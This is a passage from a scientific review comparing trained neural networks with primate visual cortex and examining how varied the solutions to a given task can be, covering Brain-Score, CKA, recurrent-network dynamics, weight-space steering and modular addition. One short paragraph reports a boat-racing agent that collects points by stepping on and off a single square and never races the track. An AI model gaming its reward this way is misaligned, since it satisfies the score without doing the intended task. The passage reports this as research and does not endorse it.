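Some studies have also varied the task, which is the comparison that matters most for the contravariance principle. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, found that even large architectural differences, such as a lack of convolution, had very little effect on how well networks predicted brain responses, while the training task had clear effects. Networks trained to categorise images predicted the responses relatively well, and so did self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels.

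Networks don't seem to need category labels to develop representations that resemble brain responses. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes networks that learned to represent each image as a distinct item. Images of similar things still ended up close together because they share visual features, and the resulting structure resembled that of brain responses. But networks trained with some self-supervised objectives match brain responses less well than networks trained on labels.

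In a larger study, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 models and found that the set of training images had a more consistent effect on brain predictivity than the architecture or objective. This report counts the training images as part of the task, so the result does show that the task matters. It gives less support to the original claim, which was about the pressure to recognise objects. Any objective that makes a network represent the main ways natural images differ might do nearly as well.

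### Would the method recognise the right model?

When very different networks get similar scores, they may all resemble the brain equally, or the score may not reflect their differences. Researchers can't check which is true on a real brain because they don't already know the correct model of it. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew.

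Han and colleagues used six architectures: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolution nor attention in the usual sense. One network stood in for the brain, and candidate models were compared with it. The candidates included another copy of the same architecture, in most cases trained from different starting weights. The researchers sampled up to 3,000 units per layer and used 3,200 images of the kind that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT. Conditions were much better than in any experiment on animals, because there was no recording noise and the correct architecture was always among the candidates.

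For most layers, regression gave the highest median score to the right architecture. But for several layers in three of the networks, a wrong architecture scored highest. The recurrent network CORnet-S sometimes best matched the activity of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who had those results for an unknown system would have concluded that it was recurrent.

Researchers have drawn conclusions of this kind about the real brain. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, reported that recurrence was the main factor that predicted Brain-Score among variants of CORnet-S, and presented CORnet-S as the best current model of the ventral stream. They also reported that activity in the model's IT layer changed over time much as it does in monkeys, which is evidence that regression on averaged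 responses can't provide. The brain certainly has recurrent connections, and Han and colleagues' result means only that a high score can't establish this.

Centred kernel alignment did better and always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by a small margin. To measure the margin, Han and colleagues computed an identifiability index from the right architecture's score, *s*, and the average score of the wrong ones, *s̄*:

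$$I = \frac{s-\bar{s}}{s+\bar{s}}$$

For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give an index of 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and rendered objects than for images of texture and noise, even in early layers. Brain-Score used texture and noise images to test V1 and V2. Han and colleagues had only 135 of these images, compared with about 3,000 of each other kind, which may have contributed to the poor result.

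They then tested whether the method could identify a network's general design when the exact network was not among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks. For ResNet34, a convolutional target, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly in 6 of 18 layers using regression, or in 7 using centred kernel alignment. So it may be hard to tell from such scores whether a brain does something like convolution or something like attention.

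Oddly, AlexNet predicted the macaque brain's responses about as well as it predicted those of another AlexNet, or slightly better. Scores for different targets probably aren't comparable, since some responses are easier to predict than others. Even if they were, a network that predicts the brain about as well as it predicts another copy of itself is not evidence that the brain uses the network's architecture.

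*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a simulated zebrafish, for which the researchers knew the whole circuit from the eye to the motor system. They used a search guided by a language model to find programs that predict the activity of the simulated neurons. The search found models with state-of-the-art accuracy on held-out data, but these failed on new kinds of stimuli because they had learned statistical shortcuts. When the researchers gave the search information about the circuit's structure, it recovered the mechanism.

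### Prediction and explanation

In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known case against treating these networks as explanations of vision. They argued that scoring a network's predictions over a collection of photographs is not an experiment, because the researchers don't vary anything to test a particular explanation. Many features of natural images are correlated, so a network may predict brain responses well by using a different feature from the one the brain uses.

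Suppose that in some set of images, an object's texture has a correlation of 0.8 with its shape. A network that responds only to texture can then predict a neuron that responds only to shape with a correlation of 0.8, which is 64% of the variance. Testing on held-out images from the same set won't expose the error, because texture and shape are correlated there too. On images that combine shapes and textures at random, the correlation between the network's predictions and the neuron's responses would fall to zero. This problem could arise in practice, because many image classifiers rely on texture more than people do.

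More targeted comparisons have found differences that a high average score can hide. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that the brain's representation of an object becomes more stable under changes in properties such as size and position from lower to higher visual areas, but becomes less stable from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. This difference is good evidence that the two systems group objects differently.

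de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, asked whether networks with higher Brain-Scores also represent textures in a more human-like way. They took 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "woven", and clustered them by the correlations between features in each of 12 networks. The best clustering recovered about half of the information in the human labels. How well a network did had no significant correlation with its average score on Brain-Score's vision benchmarks (−0.13). With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 in size to reach significance, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. It does give reason to doubt that a high Brain-Score carries over to other visual abilities.

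Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) defend the approach in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, arguing that these networks are hypotheses about mechanisms and that neural and behavioural data can falsify them. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) also defend it in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, arguing that neural networks are a way of expressing many hypotheses about computation. On this view, the failure of one network counts against that network but not against the general approach.

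That is a good defence of using networks to study the brain, but it doesn't support inferring a mechanism from a score, because a language that can express the right hypothesis can also express wrong ones that predict the same data.

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues think that much of the dispute comes from different ideas of what counts as an explanation. The mismatches are damaging for someone who wants an accurate account of the visual system's causal structure, but may not be for someone who wants a simplified model that improves understanding. Colaço and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which features of a model they attribute to the brain. A modeller might claim, for instance, that the brain processes images in a similar sequence of stages without claiming that it has no feedback connections or that it learned from labelled photographs.

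Malhotra and Bowers suggested in 2024 that networks predict IT largely because they process the backgrounds of the test images. Feather and colleagues reply that IT itself carries information other than an object's category, so a good model of IT should predict that as well. They are right that predicting responses to the background is a legitimate success, but it is poor evidence that networks and brains recognise objects in the same way, because the backgrounds in these experiments were unrelated to which object was present.

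### The order of the layers

A better argument for the networks is that their layers often match the brain's areas in the right order. Yamins and colleagues first showed that the layers that best predict V4 come before those that best predict IT. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports the same order in another classifier, where layers in the first half predicted V4 significantly better than later ones did, and the reverse was true of IT. A flexible linear map could produce a single high score, but it is harder to see why flexibility alone would produce this order.

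*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on different visual tasks with an untrained control of the same architecture. In most of the trained networks, a later layer predicted V4 best and an earlier one predicted V1 best. In the untrained network, the same layer predicted both areas best, so the architecture alone did not produce this order. Networks trained to detect edges, reassemble jigsaws or locate vanishing points also lacked it. This is some of the best evidence that the task affects how processing is arranged across a network.

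The order still doesn't show that the stages do the same thing. According to Colaço and colleagues, Sexton and Love (2022) mapped recorded brain activity into a network's layers to see whether the network could still classify images. Activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when mapped to a late layer, though it should have worked in an early layer if the two corresponded. Feedback from higher areas might explain this, since recordings from an early area can include signals that have already been through later ones. If so, the feedforward sequence of layers would be an incomplete account of the brain's sequence of steps.

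### Controlling neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) ran a more demanding test, using a network to design new images that should drive chosen V4 sites in monkeys more strongly than natural images do. When they showed the monkeys these images, many sites responded beyond their usual range. Colaço and colleagues, who are cautious about what networks explain, accept that this work predicted responses to unfamiliar stimuli much better than traditional models had.

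The test helps address the concern about confounds. The designed images look unlike ordinary photographs, so a model that relied only on the usual association between texture and shape should often fail on them. But the researchers changed the images, not the circuit, and different steps could produce the same responses, as with the two sorting programs. Controlling a neuron through the eye is therefore strong evidence about what the neuron responds to, but much weaker evidence about how the brain computes the response.

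### Using other brains as the standard

Feather and colleagues propose judging models against how much brains differ from one another. Their NeuroAI Turing Test compares the distances between animals with the distances between the model and each animal. A model passes if the two sets of distances are statistically indistinguishable and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. A model meant to represent the whole animal must also match the animals' behaviour.

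Current networks look better by this standard than against an ordinary noise ceiling. Feather and colleagues estimate that the best models of IT reach about 90% of the consistency between animals on the classic monkey data, and they consider that benchmark nearly saturated. Models of other areas, such as the dorsomedial frontal cortex, still fall well short.

The test is too easy to pass when there are few animals, and monkey studies often have only two. Two monkeys give two distances between animals, one for predicting each from the other, and two distances between the model and an animal. There are only six ways to divide four numbers into two pairs, so a permutation test can't produce a *p*-value below 1/6 and could never reject a model at the usual 5% threshold. Comparing the average distances would still give some information, but rejecting a model would require more animals.

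The standard also depends on which maps the researcher allows. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest suitable class of maps between systems, an idea they take from Thobani and colleagues' work on inter-animal transforms. The researcher finds out how flexible a map has to be to predict one animal's neurons from another's, then allows a model no more flexibility than that. If two monkeys' IT neurons don't match one to one, it would be unreasonable to require a model's units to match them that way. But if a restricted linear map is enough between monkeys, a model that needs a more flexible map resembles a monkey's IT less closely than another monkey's IT does.

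In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) first estimated how large a difference in score has to be to be meaningful, given the variation between subjects. By that criterion, many distinct models were equally good. As a further test, they required a model of one brain area to reproduce that area's pattern of alignment with the other areas. For example, one brain's V4 will match another brain's V4 well and its V1 or IT to some other degree, and a good model of V4 should have a similar profile. Models with similar scores for a single area can differ on this test.

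Most scores also measure only how well the model predicts the brain, so a network can score well even if it contains a great deal that IT lacks. Muzellec and Kar (2026) introduced reverse predictivity, which tries to predict the network's units from the recorded neurons. According to the summary in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026), they found that some of the model dimensions that help to predict the brain can't be recovered from brain activity.

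The evidence for the ventral stream supports a partial linear match between networks and the brain, which researchers have mostly tested by predicting brain responses from network activity. In the best cases this match approaches the one between two animals, and it often follows the order of the visual areas. The evidence does not show that individual units match individual neurons, let alone that networks and brains share a causal mechanism. Schrimpf and colleagues listed causal manipulations among the tests they might add to Brain-Score. A network's Brain-Score can also change without its outputs changing, so the score depends on more than how the network performs the task.

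Nakamura and colleagues' own method shows which parts of a brain's response a model predicts. They used scans of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times. Each photograph evokes a pattern across an area's voxels, the small volumes that a scanner measures. The researchers looked for directions in the space of possible patterns that one half of the repetitions could reliably predict in the other half. For each such direction *uⱼ*, they calculated how much of it a model's predictions covered:

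$$c_j = \lVert Q^\top u_j \rVert^2$$

The columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the patterns the fitted model can predict. Coverage of a direction is 1 if the model can produce all of it and 0 if it can produce none of it. Predictions from another person's brain covered about 96% of the most reliable direction and a weighted average of 87% of the first ten.

Nakamura and colleagues found 29 cases in which a trained network and an untrained network of the same architecture predicted a brain area almost equally well, with correlations no more than 0.01 apart. In 23 of them, average coverage differed by more than it usually did between two human brains of similar accuracy, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23. An untrained network that matches a trained one in accuracy is therefore not always an equally good model, and some of the earlier comparisons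 may have understated what training contributes. The study examined only V1 to V4, so it leaves open whether training has the same effect on coverage in IT.

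## How far solutions to one task can vary

Small artificial networks are easy to retrain, so researchers can train many copies on one task and measure how much the solutions vary. But these runs share the same inductive bias, so they may agree even if the task allows many other solutions. To find those, researchers have to search for networks that ordinary training doesn't produce.

Most of these experiments use small recurrent networks, which neuroscientists use to model memory and timing. Researchers often explain how such a network works by finding its fixed points, where the activity stays constant once the input stops, and its limit cycles, loops that the activity keeps following.

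### Training the same network many times

In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks on a few standard tasks, varying the architecture and other settings. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) write in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* that Maheswaranathan's group found the geometry of the networks' activity differed a lot between architectures, while the fixed points and similar structures were largely the same. If so, networks can share an algorithm even when their activity patterns look different.

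Turner and colleagues found more variety when they trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses, called Ready and Set, and must produce a third pulse as long after Set as Set came after Ready. In some networks, the activity followed different paths during the two intervals. In others, it followed a single path that ended in the output pulse, and Set moved the activity back to an earlier point on that path. Both kinds did well on the intervals used in training, but when Set came much later than in training, a network with a single path could produce its output before Set arrived. The researchers reduced each network's dynamics to a diagram of states and transitions, and the 400 networks for each task fell into a handful of types.

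They attribute the disagreement with Maheswaranathan and colleagues partly to the choice of tasks and partly to their use of unexpected inputs. To show how a task can leave room for variety, they also trained 10,000 networks, each with two neurons and four weights, to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) by time 10. Some networks had a fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle near it, and some passed through it once and faded to zero. All of these are solutions because the task did not specify what should happen after time 10.

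Often only part of a solution varies. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every network the slowest rhythm had its own population of units, but the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms differed across networks.

### Harder tasks and more similar dynamics

If the contravariance principle is right, this variety should shrink as tasks get harder. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the prediction with 3,400 networks and four tasks:

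- flip-flop memory, in which the network remembers the latest pulse on each of several channels;
- delayed discrimination, in which it reports which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger;
- sine wave generation, in which it oscillates at a frequency set by the input;
- path integration.

For each condition they trained 50 networks, normally with 128 units each, and stopped training each one soon after its error fell to a level fixed for that task. They then measured solution degeneracy in behaviour, dynamics and weights. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials with twice the length or twice the delay used in training. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, they took the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

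The researchers made the tasks harder mainly by adding independent channels. For example, they increased the flip-flop task from 3 channels to 32 and path integration from two dimensions to three. In all four tasks, the networks' dynamics became more alike and their behaviour on longer trials more consistent, but their weights became less alike. The same changes occurred in delayed discrimination when the researchers lengthened the delay or also required the network to report how much the pulses differed.

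Both halves of the result can be true, because many settings of the weights can produce the same dynamics. Huang and colleagues explain the spread in the weights by feature learning. A network can solve an easy task by combining the random features it starts with, so its weights hardly change. For a harder task it has to build new features, which takes larger changes, and networks that start in different places can end up further apart. The researchers also varied the strength of feature learning, the size of the network and the regularisation while keeping the task the same:

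| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The researchers regard the results for dynamics and behaviour as confirming the contravariance principle. Its prediction was correct, but there are several reasons to be cautious about the explanation.

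Adding channels makes a task harder by Cao and Yamins's definition, since any network that can handle 32 channels can also handle three. But each new channel poses the same problem as the others, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether more intricate problems have fewer solutions. Adding channels also reduces the network's spare capacity, since the number of units per channel falls from about 43 to four. Lengthening the delay avoids both drawbacks, but the researchers tried it on only one task.

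Some of the apparent convergence may also come from a change in the scale of the DSA measure rather than in the networks. To estimate the measure's noise, Huang and colleagues split the activity of a single network in two and measured the distance between the halves. This was about a tenth of the distance between different networks, so the networks did differ. But the noise level also fell by roughly a quarter to a half between the easiest and hardest versions of each task, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals.

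Task difficulty had no uniform effect on representations, which the researchers compared using a form of canonical correlation that ignores how one state leads to the next. They argue that the lack of a uniform effect is to be expected because recurrent networks compute through their dynamics. That is reasonable for recurrent networks, but most claims about vision and language models rest on comparisons of representations, so this experiment gives no reason to extend the principle to those claims.

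When the researchers increased feature learning on a fixed task, the dynamics became more alike and the weights less alike, as they did on harder tasks. They also found that harder tasks caused more feature learning. So harder tasks may make dynamics more alike by changing how networks learn, whether or not those tasks have fewer solutions.

The effect of network size is even clearer evidence that training matters. A larger network can implement any solution a smaller one can, because its extra units can have zero weights. Enlarging the network therefore can't reduce the number of solutions, yet the larger networks were more alike at all three levels. Since the task was the same throughout, this convergence must come from which solutions training tends to find.

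### Penalising the usual solution

To look for other solutions, Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a method called deflation. They train one network normally, then train a second with an extra penalty for resembling the first:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, S(R_2^{\perp}, R_1^{\perp})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *S* measures how well a linear map predicts the first network's activity from the second's. The symbol ⊥ means that the researchers first remove the part of the activity that directly drives the output, because that part has to match in any two networks with the same outputs. They can then train a third network with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

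For comparison, they trained 40 networks per task without the penalty, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On each task, all 40 found the same kind of solution. In the flip-flop task with three channels, for instance, an ordinary network stores each of the eight possible memories at its own stable fixed point. The first penalised network had no fixed points that stabilised the memories, and its activity oscillated. The second had an unstable fixed point for each memory. In another task, the network had to remember an angle through a delay. Ordinary networks kept the angle in an unchanging code, while the code in the first penalised network rotated throughout the delay.

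The penalised networks usually performed somewhat worse than ordinary ones under training conditions, and one seems not to have learned the angle task properly, so the solutions are not all equally good. But some penalised networks did better in difficult conditions. The one with the rotating code clearly outperformed the ordinary networks when they had to remember the angle for a long time with a lot of noise. A poor imitation of the standard solution would be unlikely to do that, so this network probably works differently.

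### Changing the weights without changing the output

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start from a trained network and change its weights gradually while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They measure how far the outputs have drifted by

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

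where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones, and the average is over a fixed set of inputs called the probe set. The drift starts at zero and can't be negative, so its slope at the start is zero too. A small change δ in the weights therefore affects it only through its curvature:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_0+\delta) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The outputs change quickly along eigenvectors of *H* with large eigenvalues and barely change along those with eigenvalues near zero. These flat directions together span the approximate null space that the method is named after.

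Take the network from the discussion of SGD, with one hidden unit and output *w*₂*w*₁*x*, and set both weights to 2. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount is a flat direction. The method then works as follows:

1. Take a small step in a flat direction, for example to (2.1, 1.9). The product of the weights has slipped from 4 to 3.99.
2. Restore the output with a few steps of gradient descent on the drift. This leads to about (2.102, 1.903), whose product is 4.00.
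3. Recompute the flat directions when necessary, because they turn as the weights change, and take another step.

After enough steps, the weights could reach (4, 1). The hidden unit would then be twice as active as at the start, but the output would be the same. A larger network has many flat directions, so the researchers can choose the steps that most reduce some measure of similarity to the original network. They can compute the whole Hessian for small networks, but for their vision network it would take up about two million gigabytes, so they compute only how it acts on particular directions.

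They first applied the method to five networks with 64 units, trained on the three-channel flip-flop task. Of the 4,611 directions in which the weights could change, about 4,400 were flat by the threshold they used for unsteered walks. Moving the weights in random flat directions was enough to make the eight fixed points disappear. The activity then kept drifting within eight separate regions, one for each memory, mostly in ways that did not affect the output. Steered networks ended up much further from their originals, by both CKA and DSA, than independently trained networks are from one another.

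All these networks gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, but the method allowed a loss of up to 0.01, whereas the original networks had trained until their loss was below 0.00005. To check whether the alternative solutions depended on this extra error, the researchers resumed ordinary training from the steered networks. The loss fell, but the networks did not return to the standard solution, so the task doesn't require a stable fixed point for each memory.

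The alternatives were less reliable in some unfamiliar conditions. One network the researchers steered using CKA recovered less well when they disturbed its activity, and one they steered using DSA gradually lost its memories over long delays. Some of these solutions would have failed the task if it had included such conditions.

Behaviour can also vary when the training signal is only a reward. In a simple boat-racing game, an agent earns points for entering marked squares in the right direction. It is supposed to go round the track, but it can earn just as many points by stepping on and off a single square. Huang and colleagues started with ten agents that raced properly and changed their weights while preserving the points they earned. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single square instead.

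### A vision transformer with different representations

The same method also worked on a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers preserved its outputs on 512 images from the scene dataset Places365 and aimed to reduce the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original.

The weights changed by only 1.3%, measured as the length of the change divided by the length of the whole weight vector. Yet the altered network's CKA with the original fell below that of all seven trained comparison models, which varied in architecture, objective and training data, and even below that of an untrained transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped by less than one percentage point, although the researchers had not used it as a constraint.

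General damage to the network does not explain the change. When the researchers added random noise to the weights until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, CKA stayed above 0.98. On new images, the altered networks also agreed with the original's predictions at least about as often as did networks that had repeated the last stage of the original's training with a different random seed.

They also made two networks more alike by steering the same transformer towards a larger one, which raised the average CKA between the two from 0.78 to 0.96. The smaller network kept about nine in ten of its predictions on new images and lost a little over one point of accuracy. So the similarity between two trained networks can rise or fall a great deal without much change in what either one does.

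The network would have a large number of flat directions whatever the task. Preserving its 1,000 outputs on 512 images imposes 512,000 constraints, but it has 22 million weights, so at least 21 million directions must satisfy those constraints to a first approximation. The network's behaviour on images outside the probe set is therefore better evidence than the number of flat directions, and that behaviour was preserved well but imperfectly. This argument doesn't apply to the flip-flop networks, because even 32 trials give them more output values to preserve than they have weights.

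### What a low CKA leaves open

A low CKA doesn't necessarily mean that a network has lost its original representation. Qian and Pehlevan show that two networks can have a CKA close to zero even though one contains an exact copy of the other's code. Suppose the first network represents its inputs with *k* variables, and the second has the same variables plus strong random activity that plays no part in the task. If this activity is spread over many units, then for *P* inputs,

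$$\mathrm{CKA} \lesssim \sqrt{k/P}$$

With three variables and 512 inputs, the bound is about 0.08. A linear map from the second network to the first would still predict perfectly, because it can ignore the random activity. Qian and Pehlevan penalised linear prediction in this direction so that random activity alone could not make the networks count as different.

This effect might explain part of the vision transformer's low score. In a separate run, Huang and colleagues steered the network with a different measure, the share of an image's nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. The result was similar, although the altered network scored slightly above an untrained one and lost a few points of accuracy. Strong irrelevant activity would also change which images are neighbours, so this run doesn't rule out the effect. A regression from the altered network to the original would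 be more informative.

The untrained transformer can't classify photographs, yet its CKA similarity to the original is higher than that of the altered network, which gives nearly all the same answers as the original. A CKA score is therefore poor evidence about which algorithm a network uses, whether or not the altered network has a new one. The evidence from the flip-flop networks is stronger because the researchers also looked for fixed points and tested how the networks responded to disturbances.

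There are also theoretical reasons to expect these scores to vary. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found that two-layer linear networks with the same hidden activity can produce different outputs, because their final-layer weights differ. Two networks can also produce the same outputs from different hidden activity, as in Ziyin and Chuang's analysis.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied nonlinear networks, where duplicating a unit is one way to change the representation. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance. If we replace the second with 100 copies and divide its outgoing weight among them, the network's output, and therefore its performance, stays the same, but CKA between the old layer and the new one is only about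 0.71. Huang and colleagues argue that their alternative solutions go beyond such rearrangements, because some have different dynamics and behave differently on new inputs.

### Brain-Score at nearly fixed outputs

A network's match to the brain can change too. Huang and colleagues took the top vision model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and steered it to predict recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) either better or worse, while preserving its outputs. Its top prediction stayed the same for at least 94% of images, but its IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719. That spread of 0.101 is larger than the 0.074 spread across seven different models. They concluded that the score depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions training happened to reach.

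That comparison somewhat overstates the method's effect, because the range of 0.10 is for the images and recording sites used in the steering. On images and sites not used in the steering, the range was 0.039, about half the spread between models. For a second, smaller transformer, the range was 0.081 on held-out images, slightly more than the spread between models. The steered networks also had an advantage over the seven ordinary models, because the researchers had adjusted them using brain data. Even so, a difference of 0.04 between two models is weak evidence that one has a more brain-like architecture or training task, because a single model's score can vary by that much while its outputs stay almost the same. The steering changed scores for IT but left those for V1, V2 and V4 essentially unchanged.

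### The task or the optimiser

Repeated training on one task often produces very similar solutions, but deliberate searches show that many others exist. These findings are compatible because repeated training shows only the solutions that training tends to reach. In the flip-flop task at least, most of the convergence comes from training, since fixed points appear in every ordinary run even though the task can be done without them.

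The optimiser may not always pull a network towards the standard solution. In the flip-flop experiment, 8,000 further steps of ordinary SGD did not bring the altered networks back to it, though much longer training might. SGD's bias determines where training finally settles in the linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang studied, but in the flip-flop networks the starting weights and the early part of training may matter more.

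Solutions may also converge because the common ones are more robust. Braun and colleagues found that networks which tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent their inputs, and have to use representations specific to the task. The two-weight network helps explain why. If noise of variance *s*² affects each weight, the output's error for an input of 1 has a variance of approximately

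$$s^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

SGD's implicit penalty is proportional to the same sum of squares, so SGD tends toward weights that withstand noise better, such as (2, 2) rather than (1, 4). When networks converge, they may therefore be converging on solutions that withstand noise. A brain would also need to withstand noise, which is some reason to expect it to have similar representations even if the task alone doesn't require them.

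Brains have other costs as well, and these can favour a different mechanism. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (2026), Qian and Pehlevan study a linear recurrent network that receives a pulse and has to reproduce its size after a delay τ. If *b*, *W* and *c* are the input, recurrent and output weights, the task imposes just one condition:

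$$c^{\top} e^{(W-I)\tau}\, b = 1$$

A network with 100 units has 10,200 weights it can use to satisfy this one equation. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution in which a single pattern of activity holds the memory throughout the delay. If we instead minimise the total activity, the best solutions pass the signal through many patterns in turn and amplify it shortly before the output is due. The total activity of a network with *N* units is at least τ/*N*, and a chain of units comes within a constant factor of this bound. These low-activity networks are more sensitive to noise, so a circuit that needs to save energy and withstand noise has to compromise.

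The task is the same in every case here, but the mechanism depends on which resources the network has to conserve. Finding the persistent solution in every trained network would therefore be weak evidence about how an animal with limited energy remembers the pulse.

The task still has some influence. Huang and colleagues trained small image classifiers of different widths on between 7 and 100 classes, then measured the share of directions in weight space that were flat, meaning that moving the weights along them didn't affect the outputs. This share rose with width and fell with the number of classes. That seems to support the contravariance principle, but part of the pattern is arithmetic, because more classes mean more outputs to preserve and a wider network has more weights to preserve them with. With 512 probe images, at least 95% of directions in the narrowest network must be flat for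 7 classes, compared with at least 37% for 100.

A second measurement largely avoids this problem. The researchers divided the curvature along their steps by the number of outputs, and the result still generally increased with the number of classes. Harder classification tasks therefore seem to leave less room for change around a trained network. This fits the principle, though the measurement covers only solutions close to one network.

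### Can the theorems still be right?

These results are consistent with Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, because zippering applies to minimal networks and trained networks can be far from minimal. When Huang and colleagues steered a flip-flop network towards having unnecessary units, they could remove 53 of its 64 units without causing any errors. If the theorem about used axes extended to this kind of network, even a perfect linear match would guarantee partners for at most 11 of the 64 units.

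The vision result is also consistent with the theorems. Huang and colleagues compared residual-stream activity after each transformer block, where the theorems lead us to expect only a linear match, which can be perfect even when CKA is low. The exact theorems also assume that the networks' outputs match on every input, whereas the altered and original transformers agree only approximately, and researchers have checked this agreement on a limited set of images.

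The theorems may thus be correct but of little use for understanding the networks people train. One way to test this would be to take networks that solve the same task differently, remove as many units as possible from each, and check whether the remaining units match. If the differences persist in networks that are minimal and have the same outputs, the theorems do not carry over to that kind of network. If the differences disappear, they came from the spare units.

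If Yamins and Nayebi are right that the need to save energy favours minimal brains, brains might be closer to minimal than trained networks are. But in Qian and Pehlevan's delayed-pulse task, saving energy favours using more units. Although a single unit can hold the memory, the network with the lowest total activity spreads it across all its units.

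## Modular addition: one small task and several accounts of its algorithm

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, because 15 is three hours past 12. The task has become the standard test of whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm. Each pair of numbers has one known correct answer, and researchers can run a network on every possible pair (12,769 for a clock with 113 numbers). A network needs only a few hundred hidden units to do the task perfectly, so people can work out what most of the units do. Even so, researchers who analyzed the same kind of network have reported different algorithms.

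### Adding with waves

A network could memorise the whole addition table, but the trained networks that researchers have decoded do something closer to reading a clock. Each number becomes an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to add angles with the school identities

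$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 210° and 240° these give 0 and 1, the coordinates of the point at 90°. The network then gives every candidate answer *c* a score,

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(15-c)}{12}\right)$$

where the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers wrap round the circle. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 but its neighbours score 0.87, a lead of only 0.13. With *k* = 5, neighbouring numbers are 150° apart, so 2 and 4 score very badly. Adding the two scores raises the lead to 1:

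| Candidate | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network quickly memorised the 30% of pairs it was trained on, but it got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay researchers call grokking. The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies, and a sum of waves at those five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its outputs. Removing any one of the five from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

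Some of this would be true of almost any good network. If a score depends only on how far *c* is from the right answer, equally in both directions, it is a sum of such waves whatever mechanism produced it. The result is informative because five waves were enough and the same five appeared in both the weights and the hidden units. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random seeds. All four used the same scheme, with three or four frequencies each, but no frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks.

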